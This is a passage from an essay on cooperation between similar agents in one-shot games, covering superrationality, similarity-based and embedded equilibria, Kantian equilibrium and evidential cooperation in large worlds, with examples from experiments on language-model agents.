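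Scores based on real behaviour had a related weakness. Kundu and colleagues measured how often pairs of models agreed on questions about moral dilemmas, personality and other subjects, then gave them those scores to use in a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual defection earned 1 point and mutual cooperation 2. The players averaged 1.73 points with scores from the moral questions, but 1.02 with scores from a very hard academic exam, on which the models' answers often differed. The average rose to 1.62 when the models instead judged their own similarity by reading each other's answers and reasoning on that exam. It isn't clear that any of these scores reliably predicts how two models will play. One of the players was GPT 5.4 mini, and a partner that trusted a high score and cooperated with it would have gained nothing.

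In a simpler experiment that Kundu and colleagues cite, Za, Panos and Cuheln (2026) told agents only whether the other player would reach the same conclusion. Cooperation depended on whether agents expected the other player to reason as they did, rather than on knowing that both players were the same model. This is how agents should cooperate if Oesterheld's point about reasons is right, since two agents built on one model could still have different instructions or reason differently about the game.

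### Where the similarity could come from

In these experiments the models could not check the score. An earlier proposal, *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023), makes the score depend on the players' own policies. Two people each submit a policy to play on their behalf. Each policy receives a single number measuring how different the two policies are, and then chooses an action. This requires much less openness than having programs inspect each other's code, as Howard's MIRROR does.

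Their standard example is equivalent to the dollar game with a dollar added to every payoff. Each person chooses a cutoff, and her policy pays if the observed difference is no greater than that cutoff. The observed difference is the gap between the two cutoffs plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each policy. If both people choose a cutoff of 1, the gap is zero, so the observed difference never exceeds 1 and both policies always pay.

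Suppose one of them lowers her cutoff to 0.9 to defect a little more. The gap is now 0.1. Her policy pays 80% of the time, which saves her an average of 20 cents. But the larger gap also makes the other policy pay only 90% of the time, which costs her an average of 30 cents. She is better off staying at 1, so mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium. The other policy reduces its cooperation by half as much as hers does, so the equilibrium holds only if the reward is at least twice the cost. Oesterheld's formula gives the same condition for a correlation of 1/2.

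Here, though, the link is causal, because a person's cutoff changes the number that the other policy will see. So even a causal decision theorist could choose to cooperate, as with MIRROR. This setup is meant to avoid the philosophical dispute about what the policy itself should do when it faces a copy. But two people who both choose cutoffs of zero or less are also in equilibrium, and their policies always refuse.

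Learning to cooperate in this way was hard. Two neural networks took turns adapting to each other in a more complicated prisoner's dilemma, in which full cooperation scored −1 and full defection −5. Starting from random policies, they generally ended in mutual defection across all 26 runs. When each network was first trained to do well both against a copy of itself and against random opponents, 26 of 28 runs reached partial cooperation, and the average score over all 28 was about −2.77. The networks cooperated almost fully at the end of this preliminary training, but quickly unlearned some of this cooperation once they started adapting to each other.

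In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), agents infer how similar they are to each other instead of being given a score from outside. These agents are "embedded", meaning that they predict their own actions along with everything else and are uncertain about their own policies. Standard models of a learning agent treat its policy as separate from the world it is learning about. When an embedded agent considers cooperating, it treats this as evidence about what kind of world it is in, and so about what similar agents in that world will do.

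In one of their examples, two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, again with payoffs 2, 0, 3 and 1, but each cares only about the current round. Neither knows that the other is a copy. Each initially assigns this a probability α, and otherwise assumes that the other's policy was drawn independently at random. At first both may defect. Every round in which they act alike raises the probability they assign to being copies, and once it passes one half, both cooperate from then on. One half is also the value of *b* at which cooperation starts to become the better choice with these payoffs.

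This happens only if α is greater than m/(1 + m), where *m* is the initial probability that a randomly drawn policy would defect forever against an opponent that also defects. If *m* were 10%, an α just above 9% would be enough. With a smaller α, the agents defect forever even though they are identical, because the evidence never becomes strong enough. Learning how the other agent reasons can thus strengthen the correlation, whereas learning what it is about to choose, as at the post office, destroys it.

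The equilibrium concept that goes with this work, embedded equilibrium, addresses a gap in conditional probabilities. If two agents are certain to cooperate, the probability that one defects given that the other does is undefined, because neither ever defects. Classical game theory fills the gap by assuming that the other agent's behaviour would stay the same. In an embedded equilibrium, the gap is filled by a distribution, known to all the agents, that describes how their policies might depend on each other, and each agent's policy is a best response given that distribution. For twins, the distribution can rule out worlds in which they choose differently. Then if one defected, both would, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even in a game played once. If the agents instead believe that their policies are independent, the classical results return.

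The weak point is that the distribution largely determines the outcome but comes from outside, either from nature or from a designer. Embedded equilibrium makes evidential reasoning precise, but it is little help to someone who, like Lewis, doubts that agents should reason this way.

Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) later applied the framework to foundation models, the large pretrained models on which current AI systems rely, in *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*. They found that agents built on these models consistently settled into stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas if the agents planned optimally. The researchers think the agents cooperated because they inferred that their partners behave as they do. Kundu and colleagues note that these agents could see complete records of their partners' earlier moves, either in games against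 the agents themselves or in games against the same scripted opponents. Such records could let an agent build a detailed picture of its partner, so Kundu and colleagues showed their own models only a number. The records also reconcile this cooperation with the defection that Tewolde and colleagues found, since the models in that study played once and had no such information about the other player.

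### Which results need a symmetric game?

| Result | Games it covers |
|---|---|
| Oesterheld's threshold | Derived for two players with the same options and payoffs |
| *b*-similarity equilibrium, with its thresholds and welfare bound | Symmetric games only |
| Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium: cooperation is possible | Any two-player game |
| Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium: the best equilibrium pays both players equally | Symmetric games in which each action adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff |
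| Embedded equilibrium | Agents may have different actions and rewards, but the prisoner's dilemma examples are symmetric |

Kundu and colleagues' definition does not directly apply to Alice and Bob, because it assumes that the other player might switch to the *same* strategy. Alice decides how many staples to make for Bob, and Bob decides how many paperclips to make for Alice, so the definition would first need a rule for matching his choices to hers. Their language-model experiments also used symmetric games, so they provide no evidence about whether correlation persists when the players have different values.

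*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* has a theorem that covers Alice and Bob, but its guarantee is weak. Any outcome that gives each player at least as much as she could secure against the most hostile opponent is an equilibrium under some measure of difference. That measure can be quite unnatural, even in a prisoner's dilemma. In one such equilibrium, one player always cooperates while the other defects a third of the time. The measure behind it treats these two unlike policies as identical and treats one of them as different from its own copy.

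The paper's assumptions rule this out in symmetric games. One is that nothing counts as more similar to a policy than its own copy. If one player were getting less than the other in the best equilibrium, she could then do better by submitting a copy of the other's policy. Alice can't gain this way, because Bob's policy specifies how to spend his budget, at his prices, on the goods she wants.

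## What does breaking the symmetry add?

The differences between Alice and Bob take away the shortcuts that copies enjoy, but being alike has disadvantages too. In some games, players are certain to lose if they all do the same thing, and in others they have nothing to offer each other because they all want the same thing.

### When copies get in each other's way

Oesterheld adapts a game from Hofstadter's column and calls it Platonia five. Twenty players each get a letter inviting them to reply. If exactly five reply, those five get a billion dollars each. Otherwise, nobody gets anything. The players can't communicate, and the winners can't share the prize.

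If all twenty reply, or none do, they get nothing, so neither option works as a common choice. The best that copies can do is randomize. Suppose each replies with probability *p*, using her own dice. There are 15,504 ways to pick five players out of twenty, so the chance of exactly five replies is

15,504 × p⁵ × (1 − p)¹⁵.

This is highest when 5(1 − p) = 15p, which gives p = 1/4. The chance that anyone wins is then about 20%, and each player's own chance is a quarter of that, or 5%. In Hofstadter's original version, exactly one of the twenty has to reply. The best probability of replying is then 1/20, and the chance of success is about 38%.

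A player who is supposed to stay silent after a bad roll has no chance of winning if she does, so she may wonder why she shouldn't reply anyway. Hofstadter answers that someone who would ignore a bad roll never really decided to follow the dice. This is a good answer among copies, because if she ignores her bad roll, she should expect the others to ignore theirs, in which case all twenty will reply.

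Oesterheld next puts a different number from 1 to 20 on the back of each letter, which doesn't change what anyone wants or can do. Before turning over their letters, the players can each adopt the rule that players with numbers 1 to 5 reply and the rest don't. Exactly five then reply every time, and a player's chance of winning, before she looks at her number, rises from 5% to 25%. All twenty still choose the same policy, but they act differently because they see different numbers.

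Exact copies could use any five numbers, since they would all pick the same ones. Players who are only similar need a set that stands out, which game theorists call a Schelling point, and 1 to 5 is a better candidate than 3, 7, 8, 11 and 12. Nobody has a reason to break the rule later. If player 12 also replied, hers would be the sixth reply and she would win nothing. But the players must choose the rule before they see their numbers. A player who already knew her number would favour a set that included it, and if every player acted on that preference, they would all reply.

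Players without numbers can sometimes make their own. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) describes a method in which each player generates a random string and shows it to the others. The strings are probably all different, so sorting them by any fixed rule gives each player a different position. But this requires a round of communication, which the rules of Platonia five forbid.

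Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, ran a similar test on pairs of agents built on one language model. The two had to collect eight targets in ten steps without exchanging messages, and if both went for the same target, neither got it. The researchers told the agents to work out a division of labour from what they could both see, and switched off the randomness in the model's output. With identical instructions, the pairs succeeded in 0.7% of episodes. Naming the agents A0 and A1 raised this to 92.7%, and labelling them "leader" and "follower" raised it to 100%. Without the advice about dividing the work, a leader and a follower never succeeded, just as the numbers on the letters are useless without a rule about who replies.

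Differences that the agents can't see in each other can help or hurt, depending on the task. In another of these experiments, Yuan and colleagues used a more ordinary prompt and showed one of the agents the list of targets in reverse order. Success rose from 41% to 95% when the agents had to choose different targets, but fell from 97% to zero when they had to choose the same one.

Copies have the advantage when the task is to match. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), people and language models answered open questions such as "name any city". When they were rewarded for matching, two copies of a model gave the same answer 72% of the time, compared with 31% for two people. When they were rewarded for differing, the copies still matched 27% of the time, compared with 4% for the people.

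A game from Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them*, shows how much players can gain from matching reliably. Two players get 12 points each if both name yellow, both name blue or both name green. They get 10 each if both name red, and nothing if they differ. Strangers who can't single out one of the three better colours do best to name red, because picking among the three at random earns only 4 on average. Exact copies who see the same list could each name the first of the three better colours they thought of and get 12.

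### Gains from different tastes and abilities

Assigning numbers to copies lets them divide up a task, but they still want the same things. Hofstadter describes two friends with nearly identical taste in music and two concerts on the same evening. Each would love to hear about the concert she misses from someone who shares her taste, but because their tastes match, both go to the same one. A friend with different preferences might go to the other concert, though her report would be less useful to them.

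Oesterheld uses a game he calls Superrational cake cutting to show what players can gain by differing. Three players with strongly correlated decision processes have strawberry and vanilla cakes. They know each other's tastes and can send each other any amount of cake, but they can't communicate, and each has to send her cake before she receives any. The table shows one redistribution he proposes.

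| | Value of a strawberry cake | Value of a vanilla cake | Cakes before | Cakes after | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | 1 | 2 | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla | 1 strawberry, 2 vanilla | 3 → 5 |
| **Player 2** | 4 | 1 | 3 vanilla | 1 strawberry | 3 → 4 |
| **Player 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 strawberry | 2 vanilla | 1 → 2 |

Everyone is better off, although the total number of cakes hasn't changed. The scale of each player's utility is arbitrary, so a point for one player isn't comparable with a point for another. Under causal decision theory, each player would keep her own cakes whatever she expected from the others, and the players would stay at 3, 3 and 1.

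The gains come mainly from a swap between players 2 and 3. Player 3's strawberry cake is worth four vanilla cakes to player 2 but only one to player 3, so both gain if player 2 gives between one and four vanilla cakes for it. In the redistribution, she gives two. She then gives her last vanilla cake to player 1, who gives nothing to anyone. Player 2 would have had 5 if she had kept that cake, but she still ends up better off than she started.

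Player 1 could gain more by also swapping her strawberry cake for one of player 3's vanilla cakes. She would then have 6, and nobody would lose anything.

Different tastes are essential here. If all three players liked both flavours equally, moving a cake could help one of them only at another's expense, no matter who held what at the start. The players don't need different holdings, since two people with opposite favourites can gain by swapping even if each starts with one cake of each kind. But holdings determine how much there is to gain and who has to give. If each player already had only the flavour she liked best, moving the cakes would gain them nothing.

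Different values don't always create an opportunity to trade. Oesterheld imagines a queen who wants only paperclips and a king in another universe who wants only staples, each with a hundred tons of steel. If both are equally good at making both products, each ton one ruler spends on the other's product is a ton not spent on their own, so they gain nothing by trading. If production becomes more efficient as output grows, trying to trade could even leave both worse off, because they get more of both products when each makes only one.

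Alice and Bob have something to trade because Alice can make staples cheaply. Suppose for every $6 she moves from paperclips to staples, Bob moves $12 from staples to paperclips. She makes one fewer paperclip and six more staples, while he makes two fewer staples and two more paperclips. Together they make one more paperclip and four more staples than if each had spent everything on their own aim.

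### Which differences damage the copies' argument?

Oesterheld treats symmetry as a matter of degree. If one player gains slightly more than the others from cooperation, the right choice may still be obvious. How much a difference matters depends on which step of the copies' argument it affects.

**Payoffs.** A small difference in payoffs is usually harmless. If one player in the dollar game received $4 from the other's payment instead of $3, both would still prefer mutual payment to mutual refusal. If she received only $1.20, she would still come out ahead with perfect correlation, but at a correlation of 0.5 she could expect only 60 cents in return for her dollar and should refuse. If she received less than a dollar, she would prefer mutual refusal however strong the correlation was, and the two players would disagree about which matching outcome is better.

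**Options.** When the players have different options, the third step may fail, because "they will make the same choice" may have no clear meaning. Player 2, for example, has no strawberry cake to send. Tohmé and Viglizzo require all players to have the same set of actions before superrationality can apply. They also note that in asymmetric games, actions with the same name can have consequences that different players value very differently. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) claims that the players' reasoning can be identical only if the game is symmetric. That seems too strict as a general rule, since the players with numbered letters used identical reasoning to reach different actions. However, they could do so only because their situations were the same until they looked.

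**Power to help.** Cooperation can still make sense when a player can't help the person who helps her. Oesterheld puts six players in a circle, where each can either give the next player $5 or keep $2 for herself. None of them can repay the player who gives to her. But if their decisions are closely correlated, a player who gives has reason to expect that the one before her gives too. The argument would be just as strong in a larger circle.

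He then turns the circle into a long line, so that the first player receives nothing and the last has nobody to help. If the players don't know their positions, each is almost certainly somewhere in the middle, so each should still give. He concludes that a powerful civilization may have reason to spare a weak one that can do nothing in return, if the two reason alike and the powerful one doesn't know whether others are stronger still.

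**Knowledge.** That proviso matters because cooperation fails if everyone knows her position. The first player has no one before her whose choice could affect her, so she keeps her $2. The second player can work this out, so she expects nothing from the first and keeps her money too. The third reasons about the second in the same way, and so on down the line. Oesterheld suggests that someone in position 42 might avoid this by not thinking the chain through and assuming that player 41, who is in nearly the same situation, will decide as she does. This remedy is fragile because it depends on her ignoring something she could easily work out. It would be safer for the players to commit to giving before they learn their positions, or to be updateless.

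Having numbers helped the players in Platonia five, who used them to carry out a plan that nobody would gain by abandoning. It badly hurt the players in the line, because each could work out from her number whether cooperation could benefit her at all.

**Manner of reasoning.** Differences in how the players reason do the most damage to the argument because they undermine its first step. If one player decides by dominance and the other by superrationality, having the same payoffs and options doesn't help. Players with different tastes can still reason alike, and Oesterheld assumes that his three cake owners do, but whether agents with different aims really do so is a separate question. In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, copies of one model gave the same answer 58% of the time when nothing depended on it, while the average over all pairs of models was 36%. The questions were about cities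 and colours and involved no conflict of interest, so the results show only that even different models share many habits.

### Three tasks that copies avoid

Player 1 in the cake game faces the same three tasks as Alice. The first is to match her choice to the others'. If she is about to send nothing, as in the proposed redistribution, it isn't clear whether she should expect player 2 to send a cake or to send nothing as well.

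She must also know what the others value. She learns this from the rules of the game, but Alice has no such source for Bob's values. Oesterheld points out that an agent with poor knowledge of someone's aims is worse at serving them.

Finally, the players have to divide the gains. Infinitely many distributions would leave all three better off than they started, but the players rank them differently. For example, player 2 could send all three of her vanilla cakes to player 3 and still get a utility of 4. Player 3 would then have 3 instead of 2, while player 1 would stay at 3 instead of getting 5.

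## What counts as the same choice when the players' situations differ?

A player facing her copy can reason that if she pays, the other will pay too. Alice can't reason so simply about Bob, because it isn't obvious which of his actions corresponds to which of hers. For example, in a simplified version of their game, Alice has $6 and Bob has $12, and each must spend all of it on a single product at the prices given earlier.

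| | Bob makes paperclips | Bob makes staples |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice makes staples** | 2 paperclips, 6 staples | 0 paperclips, 8 staples |
| **Alice makes paperclips** | 3 paperclips, 0 staples | 1 paperclip, 2 staples |

Whatever Bob does, Alice gets more paperclips by making them herself, and the same is true of Bob and staples. If both make their own, they end up with 1 paperclip and 2 staples, when they could have had 2 paperclips and 6 staples. The game is a prisoner's dilemma with unequal payoffs.

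Suppose Alice and Bob reason alike and expect to make "the same choice". If that means making the same product, they will end up with either 8 staples or 3 paperclips, and they disagree about which is better. But it could also mean that both make what the other wants, which gives 2 paperclips and 6 staples, or that both make what they want themselves, which gives 1 paperclip and 2 staples. Both prefer the first of these outcomes. The copies' argument therefore works only if choices are described by whose wants they serve, and the rules of the game don't settle whether that description is right.

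Tohmé and Viglizzo avoid the problem by confining superrationality to symmetric games, because they say other games have no common choice. One of their examples shows what can happen if we treat actions with the same name as the same choice anyway. Two players each choose *a* or *b*. If the first chooses *a*, both get nothing. If she chooses *b*, both get 2 when the second player chooses *a* and 1 when he chooses *b*. The best common action is *b*, which gives each player 1, although both would prefer the outcome that gives them 2. If we swapped the names of the second player's actions, the same rule would pick that better outcome.

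We could instead look for a way to swap the players and rename their actions that leaves the payoffs unchanged. *Similarity as an Extension of Symmetry and its Application to Superrationality* (Senci and Tohmé, 2021) applies this approach to the game of the boxing fan and the ballet fan. If they meet at either event, the fan of that event gets 2 and the other gets 1. If they miss each other, both get nothing. Boxing for the boxing fan corresponds to ballet for the ballet fan, since each is that player's favourite. But the players miss each other whether both go to their own favourite or both go to the other's.

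Senci and Tohmé therefore assign equal probability to each Pareto-optimal outcome, meaning each outcome that cannot be improved for one player without making the other worse off. The pair then always meet, half the time at each event, and average 1.5 each. They need a single coin that both can see, because with separate coins they would miss each other half the time and average 0.75. The method also doesn't apply to Alice and Bob, because their game can give him 8 staples but her at most 3 paperclips, and no renaming makes it symmetric.

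### Ruling out outcomes

Fourny's Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium, the subject of *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, does not rely on matching the players' actions. It assumes that the players are rational and correctly predict the outcome, and that this would still have been true if either player had chosen differently. The solution comes from a process of elimination.

1. For each of a player's actions, find the worst payoff it could give her. The highest of these worst payoffs is what she can guarantee herself.
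2. Strike out every outcome that gives any player less than her guarantee. A player who foresaw such an outcome would have switched to the action that guarantees her more.
3. Work out the guarantees again, counting only the outcomes that remain, and repeat until there is one outcome or none.

In the game above, Alice can guarantee herself 1 paperclip by making it, and Bob can guarantee himself 2 staples. This rules out the two outcomes in which one of them gets nothing. Alice no longer has to fear that Bob will exploit her, so making staples guarantees her 2 paperclips, and making paperclips likewise guarantees Bob 6 staples. These higher guarantees rule out the outcome with 1 paperclip and 2 staples, leaving only mutual help. The same two rounds of elimination lead to mutual payment in the dollar game, without relying on its symmetry.

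The procedure can also find an answer when no action is clearly the cooperative one. In one of Fourny's examples, one player picks a row and the other picks a column, and each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **D** | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| **E** | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| **F** | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

The row player can guarantee herself at least 5 by playing F, and the column player can guarantee himself at least 3 by playing C. Only the outcomes (6, 8), (8, 5) and (5, 6) meet both guarantees. Once the other outcomes are ruled out, D guarantees the row player at least 6 and A guarantees the column player at least 8, so only (6, 8) remains. The game's only Nash equilibrium gives (5, 6), which is worse for both players.

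Fourny assumes that no player is ever indifferent between two outcomes, which ensures that the procedure never leaves more than one. While several outcomes remain, at least one player still has two possible actions. Her guarantee must be higher than the worst payoff from one of them, so the next round eliminates another outcome. If one outcome survives, it is Pareto-optimal. An outcome that was better for one player and no worse for the other would have met every guarantee that the survivor met, so it would have survived too.

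In a symmetric game, the only surviving outcome is always Hofstadter's solution. If the players chose different actions in that outcome, swapping the players would produce a second surviving outcome. They must therefore choose the same action, and because the outcome is Pareto-optimal, that action must be the best one for them to share.

But sometimes no outcome survives, as in the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve they get 2 each, if both go straight they get nothing, and if only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. Each driver can guarantee 1 by swerving, which eliminates the crash. Without the crash, going straight guarantees 3, and no outcome gives both drivers that much, so the remaining outcomes are eliminated too. Under Hofstadter's rule, both drivers swerve. Fourny's concept therefore extends to asymmetric games but fails to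 solve some symmetric games that Hofstadter's rule can. In a test on 12 million symmetric and asymmetric games with three actions per player, about 9 million had a solution.

A more basic limitation is that the procedure uses only each player's ranking of the outcomes, so getting 1,000 instead of 1 counts for no more than getting 2 instead of 1. It therefore can't account for imperfect correlation, where the right choice depends on how much a player stands to gain and lose. It gives definite answers only because it assumes perfect prediction, which is much more than two agents can infer from reasoning in similar ways. Fourny replies that the players need only believe in perfect prediction. That may explain why someone cooperates, but if the belief is false, her partner can take advantage of her.

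### Scaling everyone's contribution

The economist John Roemer keeps the idea of a common choice but applies it to changes in what the players do. Roemer (2010) considers games in which each player decides how much to contribute. The contributions form a Kantian equilibrium if no player would like everyone's contribution to change by the same factor. The name refers to Kant's principle that we should act only in ways we could want everyone to act. In symbols, if the contributions are E₁, …, Eₙ and Vᵢ is player *i*'s payoff, then for every player

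Vᵢ(rE₁, …, rEₙ) is highest at r = 1.

Roemer (2018) explains that when players have different preferences, there is generally no single action that they would all want everyone to take. Players who contribute different amounts can still all prefer not to scale everyone's contributions up or down by the same factor.

An example comes from Grillo (2026), in *Cooperation via Universalization in Asymmetric Social Dilemmas*. Two people have incomes of 1 and 3 and can contribute to a public good. Each person's payoff is the total contributed multiplied by the income she has left. If we ask what amount both should contribute, the poorer person says 0.5 and the richer says 1.5. Now suppose that the total is Z and that a person with income *w* contributes *z*. If everyone's contribution changes by a factor *r*, she gets

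rZ × (w − rz),

which is highest at r = 1 when z = w/2. In the Kantian equilibrium, each therefore contributes half of her income.

| | Poorer person gives | Richer person gives | Poorer person's payoff | Richer person's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nash equilibrium** | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| **Kantian equilibrium** | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 3 |
| **Equal gains over Nash** | 0.1875 | 1.8125 | 1.625 | 2.375 |

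The Kantian equilibrium here is Pareto-optimal. Roemer proves that this holds whenever a larger contribution always helps the others or always harms them, except in the trivial case where nobody contributes. But this equilibrium leaves the poorer person worse off than if both had acted in their own interest. She would have good reason to refuse it, even though giving half of one's income sounds like the same sacrifice for both.

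In another of Roemer's versions, everyone adds the same amount instead of scaling by the same factor. Even with scaling, the result depends on which contribution counts as zero, as Sloev and Lianos (2026) show in *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization*. Suppose that each of two players gets the total contributed minus x²/2, where *x* is her own contribution. A selfish player, who thinks only about her own contribution, gives 1. Two selfish players get 1.5 each, while two Kantians can give 2 each and get 2 each. If a Kantian who scales contributions from zero meets a selfish player, the Kantian gives about 1.62 and gets about 1.31, while the selfish player gets about 2.12.

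Now suppose the Kantian scales only what each player gives above the selfish level of 1. The selfish player gives nothing above 1, so scaling doesn't change his contribution. The Kantian then gains nothing by giving extra, so she gives 1 and both get 1.5. Two Kantians can still get 2 each. Measuring from 1 protects the Kantian from exploitation, but it also changes what counts as "the same change".

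To make sure that everyone benefits, Grillo defines likeness by its results. Contributions count as alike if making them together gives every player the same gain over the Nash equilibrium. In the example, the poorer person gives 0.1875 and the richer 1.8125, and each gains 0.125. This assumes that we can compare one person's gain with another's. Grillo also allows gains in other fixed proportions, and proves that, with a suitable definition of likeness, the players can reach any Pareto-optimal outcome that improves on the Nash equilibrium for both. In the example, these outcomes include every split of a total contribution of 2 in which the poorer person gives between 0.125 and 0.25. We have to choose how to divide the gains before we can say which actions are alike. The definition can therefore help people who have already agreed on a division, but Alice can't use it to work out which division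 Bob has in mind.

### What each action indicates about the others

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's dependency equilibrium uses beliefs about how the players' actions are correlated instead of a rule for which actions match. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein 2023) extends the concept to players who are uncertain about each other's values and options. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is the proposal to benefit the values of distant agents who reason as we do, because doing so is evidence that they benefit ours.

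A dependency equilibrium is a probability distribution, shared by all the players, over the combinations of actions they might take. Every action with a positive probability must be at least as good for the player who takes it as any alternative, given what each action indicates about what the others will do. This means that every player's action is rational according to evidential decision theory.

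Suppose Alice and Bob both think it 99% likely that each will make what the other wants, and 1% likely that each will make what they want themselves. Alice can expect 2 paperclips if she makes staples and 1 if she makes paperclips. Bob can expect 6 staples from helping and 2 from not helping. This isn't yet an equilibrium, because the distribution gives some probability to actions that aren't best. But as the 1% shrinks towards zero, helping remains better for both, and in the limit they are certain to help each other. Spohn's definition needs such a sequence, and embedded equilibrium needs its distribution, because probabilities conditional on an action that never happens are undefined.

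The belief that their actions are linked is essential. Treutlein shows that if the players treat their actions as independent throughout the sequence, any dependency equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium. Alice and Bob would then each make what they themselves want.

If players believe that their choices are linked in some way, a very wide range of outcomes can be stable, as in the "folk theorems" for repeated games. Spohn proved for two players that any outcome at least as good for everyone as some Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium, and Treutlein generalizes the result. In the proof, the players are almost certain of the chosen outcome, but they expect that if anyone does something else, the others will play their parts in the Nash equilibrium. A player who departs from the chosen outcome can then expect at most her Nash payoff, so she has no reason to depart.

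If Alice and Bob can divide their budgets between the products, many outcomes are dependency equilibria. One is for each to spend half on paperclips and half on staples, which gives them an average of 1.5 paperclips and 4 staples. This qualifies because both do better than in the Nash equilibrium, which gives them 1 paperclip and 2 staples, although both would prefer 2 paperclips and 6 staples. In another, Alice makes only staples while Bob spends slightly more than $6 on paperclips, so he gets nearly 7 staples and she gets barely more than the one paperclip she could have made herself. Mutual refusal to help is also a dependency equilibrium, as every Nash equilibrium is.

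Each of these outcomes depends on a different belief about what Bob would do if Alice changed her mind. If she considers keeping $1 for paperclips, she might believe that Bob would also keep back a little, or that he would stop helping altogether. She can use the definition of equilibrium to work out what to do given such a belief, but not to decide which belief to have. Treutlein acknowledges that the definition barely constrains the outcome and adds a bargaining solution to select one. He also considers it too strong to assume that all the players share the same beliefs about each other, unless something such as repeated interaction or mutual simulation leads them to do so.

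### Matching procedures instead of actions

Finnveden proposes looking for sameness in how the players decide. He counts "decide what to do using algorithm Y" as an action, so two agents can take the same action even if the algorithm recommends different things to them. His algorithm approximates an ideal procedure that considers everyone who is trying to decide what to do and searches for a joint policy, which recommends an action to each of them and must meet three conditions.

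- The player following the procedure expects her values to do better than if she simply pursued them, because by following it she makes it more likely that the others do their parts.
- Everyone else expects the same for their own values, given their own estimates of how strongly the players' decisions are linked.
- The policy is easy to agree on without talking. For example, it is Pareto-optimal by the players' own lights, divides the gains fairly, and either stands out as a natural choice or still works if others arrive at a slightly different policy.

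In one of Finnveden's examples, Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can send Alice any amount of money. Each thinks that following the procedure makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to follow it. Alice therefore needs to be offered more than $2 to make up for her dollar. Bob can afford to send at most $2.50, which is the value of a 50-point increase in his chance of receiving $5. Finnveden suggests that the procedure might settle on $2.33, since each would then expect to gain about 17 cents.

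The procedure determines whether Alice's $1 counts as "the same" as Bob's $2.33, so the players' common choice is whether to follow the procedure. Finnveden thinks this choice may be closely linked across very different agents, because the argument for following the procedure is abstract. The argument is that each agent can expect a better result by its own standards, and it makes no reference to anyone's particular situation.

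He also gives a case where the procedure seems to go wrong. Three players, *i*, *j* and *k*, each have a button.

- *i*'s button takes $1 each from *i* and *k* and gives $3 to *j*.
- *j*'s button takes $1 each from *j* and *k* and gives $3 to *i*.
- *k*'s button takes $1 from *k* and gives $1 each to *i* and *j*.

They can also send each other money. If nobody presses, everyone gets nothing. If *i* and *j* press, they gain $2 each and *k* loses $2. If all three press, *i* and *j* gain $3 each and *k* loses $3, unless they compensate her.

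Taken literally, the procedure should find a policy that leaves all three better off than if nobody cooperated. For instance, they could all press their buttons and share the total gain of $3 equally. But *i* can reason that if she follows a procedure that cooperates with *j* and ignores *k*, then *j* will probably do the same, and they will get $2 each. No deal among all three can match this for *i* and *j* without leaving *k* worse off than if nobody cooperated, because *i* and *j* would need at least $4 between them and there is only $3 to share. Finnveden thinks *i* and *j* are more likely to leave *k* out, unless some wider consideration of fairness stops them.

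The procedure fails here because it compares following the policy only with a world where nobody cooperates. *k* would prefer that world to anything except a fair deal, but she can't bring it about by refusing to take part. If helping anyway is evidence that the other two will send her some money, she might lose $1.50 instead of $2. Finnveden doesn't know how to build this reasoning into a general procedure, or whether *k* would be justified in believing it.

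### Choosing the description

The three-button example raises the original problem again at the level of rules, because *i* and *j* could share either "follow the procedure that is fair to all three" or "follow the procedure that suits the two of us." Finnveden acknowledges that his examples let agents choose only between his procedure and pursuing their own values, when they could also look for a different procedure that serves them better. Alice, for instance, could follow the procedure but claim slightly more than a fair share. If Bob reasons as she does, he may do something similar, but she would need to know how much extra he would claim, and from what starting point.

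Choosing a description because it makes cooperation the best option would be circular. Grillo's theorem shows that we can find some definition of likeness for every efficient outcome that benefits both players, and the folk theorem shows much the same for beliefs. The existence of a suitable description is therefore no reason to think that Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's. Exact copies in identical situations avoid this problem because they do the same thing however we describe it.

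It is better to choose the description that fits how the agents actually reach their decisions, whether or not it would let them trade. Suppose identical software ran both factories and had a fault that sometimes made it favour staples. If Alice's factory made staples, that would be evidence that Bob's was making them too. The right match would then be "make the same product", which wouldn't support cooperation. But if Alice and Bob each work out what they want, what the other wants and whether to help, "make what the other wants" is a much better match.

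By this standard, Finnveden's proposal is better grounded than defining likeness by equal gains, since it offers a reason to expect different agents to face the same question. But that reason applies only to agents who ask the question and roughly agree on what answer is fair. Finnveden wonders whether the procedure still works when everyone is guessing wildly about everyone else's beliefs, and whether a rough attempt at it is evidence that more sophisticated agents are following a much more advanced version. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, expects agents to be much more strongly correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. In that case, Alice's decision to follow the procedure would mainly be evidence about other agents who want paperclips, and they have nothing to trade with her.

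## How can each side make its action depend on the other's policy without contact?

Alice may have a reason to help Bob even if she can infer nothing about his reasoning from her own. He might be good at predicting her, and might make paperclips for her only if he predicts that she will make staples for him. What he does then depends on her choice, even though they exchange no messages and may think quite differently.

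### Three reasons to cooperate

A player in a one-round prisoner's dilemma can have three reasons to cooperate. She may care about the other player, she may expect him to choose as she does because they reason alike, or she may expect him to act on a prediction of her choice. Let *K* (kindness) be how much she values a dollar in his pocket, as a fraction of how much she values a dollar in her own. Let *C* be the correlation between them, and let *R* (reciprocity) be the further increase in his chance of cooperating that comes from his predicting her choice.

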